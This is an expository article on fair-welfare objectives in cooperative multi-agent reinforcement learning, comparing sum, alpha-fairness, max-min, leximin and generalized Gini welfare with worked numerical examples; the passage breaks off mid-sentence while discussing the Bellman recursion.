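# Fair-welfare objectives in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

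## Why the sum of returns can be a poor objective for a team

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act well as a group. They may run traffic lights, steer patrol robots or set the sending rates of computers on a network. Their designers usually optimize a total, such as the waiting time of all cars or the amount of data carried for all users. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) calls this focus unsatisfactory because the users' interests conflict and the total can be good even when some users get almost nothing. A fair-welfare objective replaces the total with a function that also rewards an even distribution.

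### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning with a single agent, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The agent then receives a number, the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action. With several agents, all act at once, and the next state depends on all their actions. Each agent typically has only a *local observation*, a partial view of the state, so it helps to remember earlier observations and actions. Amato (2024) warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies based only on the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory.

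Amato uses "cooperative" only for problems in which all agents share one joint reward, which leaves no distribution of rewards among agents to assess. Work on fairness keeps a separate reward $r_{i,t}$ for each agent $i$ at each time step $t$. Zimmer and colleagues instead assign rewards to users, who may be individuals or groups, so that one agent can serve several users. The simplest case has one user per agent.

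An agent's *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. The policies of all agents taken together form the *joint policy* $\pi$, and $J_i(\pi)$ stands for the return that agent $i$ can expect under it. The *total-return objective*, also called the utilitarian objective, is then

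$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(\pi)$$

for a team of $N$ agents. Maximizing the average return comes to the same thing as long as $N$ stays constant.

The sum is popular for a good technical reason. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a programmer can add up everyone's rewards at each step and give the total to any algorithm built for a single reward. Most fair objectives don't allow this. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a non-linear function of the returns generally can't be split into rewards for single steps. How much one more unit of reward should count for an agent depends on how much that agent gets over the whole episode.

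### How the agents learn

Many of the methods in this field are *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy in the direction that raises the expected return. The oldest and simplest, REINFORCE, tries an action $a$ on an observation $o$, waits to see the return $G$ from that step onwards, and makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \gamma^t\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

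where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A high return thus makes the action more probable. The trouble is noise, because $G$ also reflects luck and everything that happened later. Most methods therefore train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return that the current policy will earn from a given point, and compare each outcome with the prediction.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. It is defined as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$. If the critic predicted a return of 10, and the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state comes to 12, the estimated advantage is +2 and the update makes the action more likely. In a team with separate rewards, each joint action has one advantage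 $A_i$ per agent, and these can differ in sign because an action that helps one agent may hurt another. Under the total-return objective, the learning signal is the sum of these advantages, as Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) note in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

It also matters who has what information during and after training. Amato and the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) both sort methods into three arrangements on this basis.

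- **Central training and execution.** One controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. Coordination is easy in principle, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially. Four agents with five moves each have 625 joint actions; ten such agents have almost ten million.
- **Centralized training with decentralized execution.** The agents learn together, often in a simulator, where a critic may use the full state and everyone's rewards. Once training is over, each agent acts on its own observations. Amato calls this the most common arrangement.
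- **Fully decentralized.** No centre exists at any stage. In the definition that Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, use, agents learn and act on local information only, though they may exchange messages with their neighbours.

Fairness is harder to achieve when agents are fully decentralized. Whether an agent has too much or too little depends on what the others have, and a fully decentralized agent doesn't have access to that information.

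### One resource, four agents

Jiang and Lu devised a small task that clearly shows the weakness of the sum of returns. Four agents move on a 5×5 grid, and one square holds a resource, which stands for something like a processor that runs jobs. Two agents cannot occupy the same square. The agent on the resource square earns a reward of 1 per time step, and the others earn nothing. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

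If one agent reaches the resource square immediately and stays there throughout, the undiscounted returns are (1000, 0, 0, 0). If the four agents instead take equal turns, with no time lost reaching the square or changing places, the returns are (250, 250, 250, 250). Both totals are 1,000, so the total-return objective ranks the two outcomes as equally good. The discounted totals are also equal for any $\gamma$, because the team earns a total of 1 at every step in both cases.

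Now suppose that changing places takes time. The agents work in slots of 25 steps, using the resource for 24 and swapping over in the last one. Each agent gets ten of the 40 slots, so the returns are (240, 240, 240, 240) and the total is 960. The monopoly's total is 1,000, which is higher by 40 even though three agents get nothing. A designer who trains on the sum is therefore training for the monopoly, perhaps without noticing.

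The same problem appears in the advantages used for training. Under a policy where whoever holds the resource keeps it, a handover that wastes one step with 500 steps to go has an advantage of −500 for the agent that leaves and +499 for the agent that takes over. The sum is −1, so training on the total makes the handover slightly less likely. If the handover wasted no steps, the two advantages would cancel and training would favor neither outcome, so the result would depend on starting conditions and exploration. Jiang and Lu note that a higher sum of rewards does not mean a fairer outcome, and in their experiments agents trained on the average reward ended up with very unequal shares.

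Switching costs are only one way into the problem. Differences in ability are another, and probably the more common one in practice. Imagine two users of a radio channel, one with a connection that carries 10 units of data per time slot and one with a slightly worse connection that carries 9. If the first user gets a share $x$ of the slots, the total per slot is

$$10x + 9(1-x) = 9 + x,$$

which is largest at $x = 1$. The second user gets no slots at all, for the sake of one unit. A sum is linear in the shares, so its maximum lies at an extreme whenever the users differ, however little they differ. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as the general risk of the utilitarian objective: an efficient overall solution may sacrifice the utility of some users. Xu and colleagues write of "leader-follower" dynamics, in which part of the team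 ends up on the margins so that the collective total can rise.

The sum of returns is a reasonable objective when only the total matters. For example, if one owner runs all the robots in a warehouse and only cares how many parcels leave it, it makes no difference which robot earned the reward. The sum becomes a problem when the returns belong to somebody, or represent something that somebody receives.

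### What a fair objective should satisfy

A *welfare function* $\phi$ combines all the agents' returns into one number, and the agents try to maximize $\phi(J_1(\pi), \ldots, J_N(\pi))$. The sum is one such function. Zimmer and colleagues call a welfare function fair if it has three properties, which they take from the economics literature on social welfare.

**Impartiality** means that welfare does not depend on who gets which return, so the outcomes (3, 7) and (7, 3) must have the same welfare. This assumes that the agents or users have equal claims. A designer may well want to reject that assumption in some applications, such as traffic light control, where an ambulance should have priority over other cars.

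**Efficiency** means agreement with Pareto dominance, so welfare must rise if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. For example, (5, 6) must rank above (5, 5), even though it is less equal. Not everyone counts efficiency as part of fairness, but Zimmer and colleagues argue that without it, an outcome in which all users get nothing would be as good as one in which all of them get 100. A pure measure of inequality has this defect. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean, is zero at both (1, 1) and (100, 100).

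**Equity** means favouring more equal distributions. It rests on the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. If one agent has more than another, moving an amount smaller than the gap from the richer to the poorer must raise welfare. For example, moving 2 units turns (2, 8) into (4, 6), so (4, 6) must score higher. The amount must be smaller than the gap because moving all 6 units would only swap the agents' returns, giving (8, 2), which must score the same as (2, 8) under impartiality.

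The sum passes the first two tests but fails the third, equity, as Siddique and colleagues observe of linear functions in general. It ranks (2, 8) and (4, 6) equally because both add up to 10. In the shared-resource example, the monopoly and equal turns tie in the same way when handovers are free. Three Pigou-Dalton transfers of 250 turn the monopoly's returns into those of equal turns, so every welfare function with the equity property ranks equal turns higher.

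When handovers reduce the total return, the three properties no longer determine whether monopoly, (1000, 0, 0, 0), or turn-taking, (240, 240, 240, 240), ranks higher. Neither dominates the other, and no series of transfers turns one into the other, because transfers keep the total constant and turn-taking yields 40 units less. A welfare function that gives only slightly more weight to lower returns satisfies all three properties and still ranks monopoly first, while one that gives them much more weight ranks turn-taking first. Being "fair" in this formal sense is therefore a fairly weak requirement, and a designer who accepts it must still decide how much total return to give up for how much equality.

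### Who sets the objective

The discussion so far assumes that someone can choose $\phi$ and make the agents pursue it. This is realistic for many systems. For example, a city owns all the controllers it installs at its crossings and can train each one on any objective it likes. Zimmer and colleagues similarly assume a system designer who must serve many users fairly, and they consider a game-theoretic treatment more suitable for agents that do not cooperate. Xu and colleagues also assume a "fully-cooperative" setting, in which the agents have separate rewards but all maximize the same fair function of them.

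In other systems, each agent has its own objective. The cars on a road belong to different people, and companies that share a network each want capacity for themselves. A designer can propose a fair joint policy, but any participant may depart from it if doing so benefits them.

The difference is easy to miss because both settings use the same terms. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, and Xu and colleagues prove that the joint policies their idealized procedure converges to are Nash equilibria. In their definition, an agent gains only by improving the shared fair objective, which is the designer's measure of the team's outcome. An agent might still be able to get a better outcome for itself by changing its policy.

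On the shared resource, the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether turn-taking is stable. If the designer's welfare function ranks turn-taking first, no single agent can improve on it by that standard. But if each agent is judged by its own return, the first agent on the square can do better by staying there, since nobody can push it off and its return rises from 240 to 1,000. The monopoly is stable when judged by individual returns, because the three agents without the resource get nothing whatever they do, and the agent holding it gains nothing by leaving.

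Whether training is centralized or decentralized depends on what information the agents have, so the members of a fully decentralized team can still all work for a common objective. Jiang and Lu's comparison methods include "Independent" agents, which each maximize their own return, and "Avg" agents, which also learn separately but maximize the team's average return.

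## Choosing the welfare function

Many welfare functions are impartial, efficient and equitable, and they can disagree about which joint policy a team should learn. Suppose three agents can follow only three joint policies, with these expected returns for agents 1, 2 and 3:

- A = (12, 6, 1)
- B = (7, 5, 4)
- C = (4.5, 4.5, 4.5)

None of the three policies Pareto-dominates another. Policy A has the largest total, 19 against 16 for B and 13.5 for C, but it leaves agent 3 with very little. Moulin (2004), an economics book on fair division, discusses three interpretations of collective welfare for utilities measured on a numerical scale: their sum, their product, and *leximin*, which gives priority to the worst-off. Here the total-return objective, which maximizes the sum, selects A. Maximizing the product selects B (the products are 72 for A, 140 for B and about 91 for C), and leximin selects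 C.

### Alpha-fairness and proportional fairness

The sum and the product both belong to a family called *alpha-fairness*:

$$\phi_\alpha(J) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} U_\alpha(J_i), \qquad U_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \neq 1 \\ \log x & \text{if } \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain sum of the returns. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the sum of their logarithms, called *proportional fairness*. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, proportional fairness ranks outcomes the same way as the product of the returns, which economists call *Nash welfare*. For every $\alpha$ above 0, $U_\alpha$ keeps rising but gets flatter, and Zimmer and colleagues note that this gives the function all three fairness properties. The returns must be positive.

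The slope of $U_\alpha$ at $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$, so a small gain in return raises welfare more when it goes to an agent that has less. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) expresses this as an exchange rate. If agent $i$ has less than agent $j$, a small gain for $i$ makes up for a loss to $j$ that is $(J_j/J_i)^\alpha$ times as large. In policy A, agent 1 has 12 times the return of agent 3, so a small gain for agent 3 makes up for a loss to agent 1 that is about 3.5 times as large at $\alpha = 0.5$, 12 times at $\alpha = 1$ and 144 times at $\alpha = 2$.

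The values of $\phi_\alpha$ are hard to interpret, and above $\alpha = 1$ they are all negative. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a "certainty-equivalent" version that ranks outcomes in the same order but is in units of return:

$$\rho_\alpha(J) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean. If every agent received a return of $\rho_\alpha$, the outcome would be exactly as good as the actual one. For the three policies it comes to:

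| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 6.33 | 5.33 | 4.50 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.31 | 5.26 | 4.50 | A |
| 0.6 | 5.08 | 5.25 | 4.50 | B |
| 1 (product) | 4.16 | 5.19 | 4.50 | B |
| 2 | 2.40 | 5.06 | 4.50 | B |
| 8 | 1.17 | 4.54 | 4.50 | B |
| 9 | 1.15 | 4.495 | 4.50 | C |

The choice changes from A to B at a value of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, and from B to C at a value between 8 and 9. A designer who tried $\alpha = 1$, 2 and 5 would choose B each time.

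The family comes from research on computer networks. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied rules by which computers adjust their own sending rates, and showed that the rates are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. Kelly's definition looks different from the one above. A set of rates $x^*$ is proportionally fair if, for any other feasible rates $x$, the proportional gains and losses add up to zero or less:

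$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_i^*}{x_i^*} \le 0.$$

In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) replaced the denominator with $(x_i^*)^\alpha$ and proved that the rates satisfying the new condition are the ones that maximize $\sum_i U_\alpha(x_i)$. They also allowed a separate weight for each user, which gives up impartiality.

The two definitions agree for sending rates because any mixture of two feasible sets of rates is also feasible. They can disagree when the choice is limited to a short list of policies. Going from B to A gives relative changes of $+5/7$, $+1/5$ and $-3/4$ in the three returns, a total of about $+0.16$, even though B has the larger product. Because the total is positive, some mixture of A and B has a larger product than B alone. If the team followed A in a tenth of its episodes and B in the rest, the expected returns would be (7.5, 5.1, 3.7),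 with a product of about 141.5 instead of 140. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about Gini welfare, described below, where a policy that randomizes can be fairer than any deterministic one.

Mo and Walrand wanted an adjustable parameter because people disagree about what is fair even in small networks. In their example, connection 1 crosses two links, and connections 2 and 3 each use a different one of them. If each link has a capacity of 6, rates of (0, 6, 6) give the largest total, 12, but leave connection 1 with nothing. Equal rates of (3, 3, 3) total only 9, and one can object that connection 1 then uses more of the network than the others. Alpha-fairness gives connection 1 a rate of $6/(1 + 2^{1/\alpha})$, which is 2 at $\alpha = 1$, about 2.5 at $\alpha = 2$ and close to 3 for very large $\alpha$. On a single link, every $\alpha$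 above 0 gives equal shares, so the choice of $\alpha$ matters only when equal rates would lower the total.

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same functions to agents' expected returns. They compare two jobs that compete for one machine. Say one job earns 10 per unit of machine time and the other earns 1. If $s$ is the first job's share of the time, alpha-fairness sets

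$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \Big(\frac{10}{1}\Big)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

The more productive job gets about 91% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, half at $\alpha = 1$ and 24% at $\alpha = 2$. As $\alpha$ grows further, its share falls towards 1/11, where both jobs earn the same. Proportional fairness ($\alpha = 1$) thus separates functions that favor the more productive agent from functions that compensate the less productive one.

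Setting $\alpha = 1$ maximizes the product, which John Nash derived in 1950 from axioms about how two people should settle a bargain. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* mentions this as a possible justification for $\alpha = 1$. However, the survey *Operational Research* (2023) points out that under Nash's solution some people can lose when the set of options grows. This happens with the three policies. If only C were available, agent 3 would get 4.5. Once B is available too, maximizing the product selects B and agent 3 gets 4.

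### Max-min, regularized max-min and leximin

*Max-min welfare* is the smallest return, $\min_i J_i$. Maximizing it selects C, whose smallest return is 4.5, compared with 4 and 1 for the others. *Operational Research* traces the criterion to the philosopher John Rawls and his difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off person or social class.

Max-min is impartial, but it fails the other two tests. It gives the same value to (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 9, 20), so training on it does not reward collecting the extra 20 units. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) warn in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that it often leads to inefficient solutions. The waste is greatest when nobody can help the worst-off agent. If agent 3 gets a return of 1 whatever the team does, and the others always get at least as much, every policy has the same value.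 Max-min fails the equity test for a similar reason. Moving 2 units from agent 1 to agent 2 turns A into (10, 8, 1), which is more equal, but the minimum is still 1.

*Regularized max-min* adds a small weight $\varepsilon$ on everyone else's return. Writing $J_{(1)} \le J_{(2)} \le \ldots \le J_{(N)}$ for the returns sorted from lowest to highest, it is

$$J_{(1)} + \varepsilon\,\big(J_{(2)} + \ldots + J_{(N)}\big).$$

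This function is efficient because every agent's gain counts. Policies A, B and C score $1 + 18\varepsilon$, $4 + 12\varepsilon$ and $4.5 + 9\varepsilon$, so C scores highest if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6, B between 1/6 and 1/2, and A above 1/2. The function still isn't equitable, since (12, 6, 1) and (10, 8, 1) both score $1 + 18\varepsilon$. Zimmer and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that used regularized max-min, where the distribution among agents other than the worst-off may be unfair.

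Leximin compares the lowest returns first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. It ranks (4.5, 9, 20) above C and (10, 8, 1) above A, and it has all three properties. Its drawback is that no gain to the other agents can make up for even a small loss to the worst-off. For example, it prefers (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) to (4.49, 100, 100).

Papers differ on which of these rules alpha-fairness approaches as $\alpha$ grows. Ju and colleagues give max-min, while Zimmer and colleagues give leximin. Max-min describes the limit of the certainty-equivalent value, which tends to the smallest return. But when two outcomes have the same smallest return, a large $\alpha$ still ranks them as leximin would. The phrase "max-min fair" also has a second meaning. Mo and Walrand use it to mean that no rate can rise without lowering another rate that is equal or smaller. In their two-link example, connections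 1 and 2 share one link. If that link has a capacity of 2 and the other has a capacity of 10, the minimum rate can't exceed 1. The rates (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 9) both reach this limit, but only (1, 1, 9) is max-min fair in Mo and Walrand's sense.

### Generalized Gini welfare

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized Gini inequality indices*, is the usual reference for a second family. *Generalized Gini welfare* is a weighted sum of the sorted returns:

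$$G_w(J) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k J_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \ldots > w_N > 0.$$

With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, policy A scores $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 6 + \tfrac18 \cdot 12 = 3.5$. Policy B scores 4.125 and C about 3.94, so B ranks highest. Many papers scale the weights to add up to 1, which doesn't change the ranking of the policies. The function is impartial because each agent's weight depends on the rank of its return, not on which agent it is. Agent 3 has the weight of 1/2 in policy A only because its return is the lowest.

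For equity, the weights must strictly decrease from the worst-off agent to the best-off. If a small amount $\delta$ moves from the agent at rank $m$ to a poorer agent at rank $k$ without changing the order, welfare changes by $\delta(w_k - w_m)$, which is positive only if $w_k > w_m$. The weights must also be positive for the function to be efficient, since otherwise gains to the best-off agent would not increase welfare.

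*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the weights never increase and are not negative. This definition includes several of the rules above as special cases. Equal weights give the sum, weights of (1, 0, 0) give max-min, and (1, $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$) gives regularized max-min. Leximin is the limit as the ratio of each weight to the next goes to infinity. The looser definition doesn't guarantee equity for every rule in the family.

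The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality and is not itself a welfare function. It does not account for efficiency alone, so *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* uses the mean return minus the mean times the coefficient. For three agents, this equals generalized Gini welfare with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Policy A has a mean of 6.33 and a Gini coefficient of about 0.39, so it scores 3.89. Policy B scores 4.67 and C scores 4.5, so B again ranks first.

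A designer who doesn't want to choose every weight separately can make each one a fixed fraction $q$ of the one before. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 correspond to $q = 0.5$. The team then picks A if $q$ is above about 0.68, C if it is below about 0.36, and B in between. Changing $q$ has much the same effect as changing $\alpha$, but the two families weigh agents against each other differently. Gini weights depend only on rank. With $q = 0.5$ and three agents, a one-unit gain for the lowest agent offsets a four-unit loss for the highest, whether the gap between their returns is 0.1 or 1,000. In alpha-fairness, the trade-off depends on the ratio of the two returns and is close to one for one when they are nearly equal.

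A Gini welfare function with all three fairness properties can still leave a user with nothing. In the radio channel of the previous section, with rates of 10 and 9 units per slot and Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the best division gives both users the same return, about 4.74. If the slower user's rate falls to 1, each unit it gains takes ten from the faster user. The weights justify a loss of at most two, so the faster user gets the whole channel. Alpha-fairness never leaves a user with nothing in this setting, because the slope of $U_\alpha$ becomes infinite as a return approaches zero.

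*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* gives another way to write generalized Gini welfare, as the smallest weighted sum that results from handing out the weights in any order:

$$G_w(J) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{\sigma(i)} J_i,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways of assigning weights to agents. Each assignment gives a linear function of the returns. The smallest of several linear functions is concave and consists of flat pieces, with kinks where two agents change ranks. At policy C, all three agents are tied. If one of them gains a small amount $\delta$, it becomes the highest and welfare rises by $\delta/8$. If it loses $\delta$ instead, it becomes the lowest and welfare falls by $\delta/2$. There is no single slope at such a point, which matters for training methods that follow gradients.

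### Negative returns and the position of zero

Researchers have not settled on one family of welfare functions. Siddique and colleagues treat Gini welfare as the standard choice in their work on inference-time alignment, while *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, uses alpha-fairness. Zimmer and colleagues leave the choice open because it depends on the problem. Whether returns can be zero or negative also matters in practice.

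Alpha-fairness is not meaningfully defined for negative returns, and for $\alpha \geq 1$ it is minus infinity whenever any return is zero. The product form, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, gives a welfare of 0 both to a monopoly on the shared resource, (1000, 0, 0, 0), and to (500, 500, 0, 0). Ju and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every reward in an episode of $H$ steps is at least $\varepsilon/H$, so that every return is at least $\varepsilon$.

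Many real objectives are costs, though, and costs are negative returns. Suppose the three policies control traffic lights and three groups of drivers wait for the following numbers of minutes:

- A: 3, 9 and 14
- B: 8, 10 and 11
- C: 10.5 each

The obvious remedy is to subtract each waiting time from some maximum, but the choice of maximum can change which option wins. With a maximum of 15 minutes, the returns are exactly the A, B and C used so far, and B has the largest product. With a maximum of 19 minutes, they become (16, 10, 5), (11, 9, 8) and (8.5, 8.5, 8.5). The products are 800, 792 and about 614, so A wins, even though the waiting times are the same. The ranking changes because adding the same number to every return brings their ratios closer to 1, and alpha-fairness depends on ratios.

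*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) handles the problem by subtracting the lowest payoff that any player can get. This rule is definite, but it doesn't make the zero meaningful. It also sets the lowest payoff to exactly zero, so the logarithm of the product is still minus infinity whenever a player receives that payoff. Some applications have a natural zero. In Nash's bargaining problem, zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree, and the product multiplies their gains above that level. If agents have an outside option, a designer can use its payoff as the zero.

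Gini welfare avoids the difficulty because it can take the waiting times directly as negative returns. The scores are then −9.625 for A, −9 for B and about −9.19 for C. B still scores highest, by the same margins as before, because adding a constant to everyone's return raises every policy's score by the same amount. The sum and max-min also have this advantage.

### Comparing returns between agents

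So far, we have assumed that one unit of return means the same for every agent. That is reasonable if returns measure something like minutes of waiting or litres of water. But in reinforcement learning, programmers often choose reward values to make training work, and two agents with different jobs may have largely unrelated reward scales.

The table below shows how multiplying one agent's rewards by ten affects the choice between A and B. The numbers in brackets are the scores of A and B, and the Gini weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

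| Welfare function | Original returns | Agent 1's rewards × 10 | Agent 3's rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A (19, 16) | A (127, 79) | B (28, 52) |
| Product | B (72, 140) | B (720, 1400) | B (720, 1400) |
| Gini welfare | B (3.5, 4.125) | A (17, 12) | B (7, 9.25) |
| Max-min | B (1, 4) | B (1, 4) | A (6, 5) |

Only the product ranks the same policy first in every column. Multiplying one agent's returns by ten multiplies the product for every policy by ten, so the ranking can't change. With the other members of the alpha-fairness family, it can. At $\alpha = 2$, for instance, the choice changes from B to A when agent 3's rewards are multiplied by ten.

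*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) builds on this property. The price of anarchy compares the welfare that self-interested players reach with the best possible welfare. In the paper's example game, rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if welfare is the sum of the players' utilities, but not if it is the product. The paper concludes that which welfare functions are permissible depends on how comparable the players' utilities are.

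*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) uses results from social choice theory to argue for Nash welfare, the product of users' rewards, when those rewards are not comparable between users. It considers assumptions ranging from rewards that express only each user's own order of preference to rewards that lie on one absolute scale for everybody. It also objects to the common view that Nash welfare is a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because the idea of a trade-off already assumes that users' rewards can be compared.

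This argument is strong when the scales are arbitrary, but the product still depends on assumptions. Each agent's return must have a meaningful zero, as the waiting times showed. Differences in an agent's return must also be meaningful, because replacing only one agent's returns with their squares or logarithms can change the ranking.

When returns are comparable, a welfare function that ignores their scale discards information that a designer probably wants to use. In the example of the two jobs, maximizing the product gives each job half of the machine's time, so one earns 5 and the other 0.5. If those numbers are arbitrary scores, equal time is about the most a designer can ask for. But if they are litres of water for two villages, one village gets ten times as much as the other. Maximizing the product would still divide the time equally if the gap were a thousandfold.

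## Deciding what is to be equal, for whom and over what period

After choosing a welfare function, a designer must still decide which returns to put into it. Each return can be an average over many episodes or the result of a single one. It can cover a whole episode or only part of it, and it can belong to an agent or to a person whom the agents serve. Two designers who both choose max-min welfare may train for opposite policies if they make these choices differently.

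### Averaging before or after applying the welfare function

Suppose two agents can allocate a prize of 10 in two ways. They can toss a coin and give the winner all of it, or they can split it, which wastes 2 and leaves each of them with 4. The coin toss has expected returns of (5, 5), but every episode ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10).

Let $R$ be the list of returns in one episode, and let $J = \mathbb{E}[R]$ be the list of expected returns. The *welfare of expected returns*, $\phi(\mathbb{E}[R])$, averages returns over episodes and then applies the welfare function $\phi$. *Expected welfare*, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(R)]$, applies $\phi$ to the returns in each episode and then averages the results. With max-min welfare, the coin toss scores 5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The split scores 4 on both, so the coin toss is better on the first measure and the split is better on the second.

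Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns are equal when welfare is the plain sum, or when returns don't vary between episodes. For concave welfare functions such as the minimum, Gini welfare and alpha-fairness, expected welfare is never higher, by Jensen's inequality.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for expected welfare because they don't want a policy to count as fair if it is unfair in every episode and evens out only across episodes. Siddique and colleagues, in their work on inference-time alignment, take the opposite side, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is non-linear. This argument is weak, since non-linearity explains why the two measures differ but not which is better.

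Indivisible prizes provide a better argument for the welfare of expected returns. Two agents can toss a coin for a prize worth 10, or always give it to agent 1. An impartial welfare function assigns the same value to (10, 0) and (0, 10), so both policies have the same expected welfare. Their expected returns differ, however: (5, 5) for the coin toss and (10, 0) for the fixed policy. The welfare of expected returns therefore ranks the coin toss higher.

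The period over which returns should be equal depends largely on whether they carry over from one episode to the next. If the same two agents play 100 episodes and keep what they win, the coin toss gives each of them about 500, with a standard deviation of 50, while the split gives each exactly 400. Most people would probably choose the coin toss. But if the prize is a village's water for the year, the village that loses the toss can't relieve that year's shortage with water it might win later.

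*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses an objective between the two. It takes the logarithm of each agent's expected return from a given starting state, adds up the logarithms, and then averages over starting states. This evens out luck during the episode before the logarithm applies, but not luck in the starting position. The difference matters in the paper's test game, where seven agents harvest apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing, because agents that start near the apples have an advantage. The experimenters limited episodes to 100 steps to study the effect of this advantage.

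The choice also affects how hard the problem is to solve. Fan and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP as most computer scientists do, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even in an environment without randomness. In their proof, items appear one at a time and each action gives the current item to one user. The best policy is then the best division of indivisible items, which earlier work had shown is hard to find. The welfare of expected returns is easier to optimize in small problems, because a randomized policy can in effect give a user half an item.

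### Memory and the Bellman recursion

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman recursion*. It defines the value of a state as the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

Past rewards add the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next, so they can't change which action is best. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end and find the best action in each state without considering how the agent got there.

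With a non-linear welfare function, rewards already received can change which action is best. In an example from Siddique and colleagues' work on Pareto-optimal policies, two users have so far received (10, 0), and the last action adds either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off one. Counting only the rewards still to come, the first action scores 2 and the second scores 5. But the complete returns are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7. An algorithm that works backwards from the last step picks the second action, which is wrong, because it ignores the rewards already received.

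Nothing in this example is random, so the recursion fails for both measures of welfare. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem dynamic inconsistency, meaning that a policy that is optimal from the start may not be optimal from a state it reaches later. The paper shows that if the environment has no permanent dead ends, whether a policy is fair-optimal does not depend on the starting state when the objective uses long-run average reward per step instead of discounted returns.

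The policy doesn't always need memory. If the team always reaches the last decision with returns of (10, 0), a fixed rule to choose (0, 10) there is enough. Memory becomes useful when different histories lead to the same state. Suppose one of two agents, chosen at random, receives one unit, and the policy then assigns a second. If the policy has a record of who received the first unit, it can give the second to the other agent, and the smallest return is always 1. Without the record, the second unit goes to the same agent half the time, so the expected minimum is 1/2.

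A policy can maximize the welfare of expected returns without the record. For example, a policy that assigns the second unit by coin toss has expected returns of (1, 1), whose minimum is 1. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the policy has access to the full state, some memoryless policy is always optimal for the welfare of expected returns, although it may have to randomize. This is because expected returns depend only on how often the team takes each action in each state, and a memoryless policy can reproduce any such frequencies by randomizing.

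For expected welfare, the usual remedy is to add the returns so far to the state. Siddique and colleagues then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in welfare,

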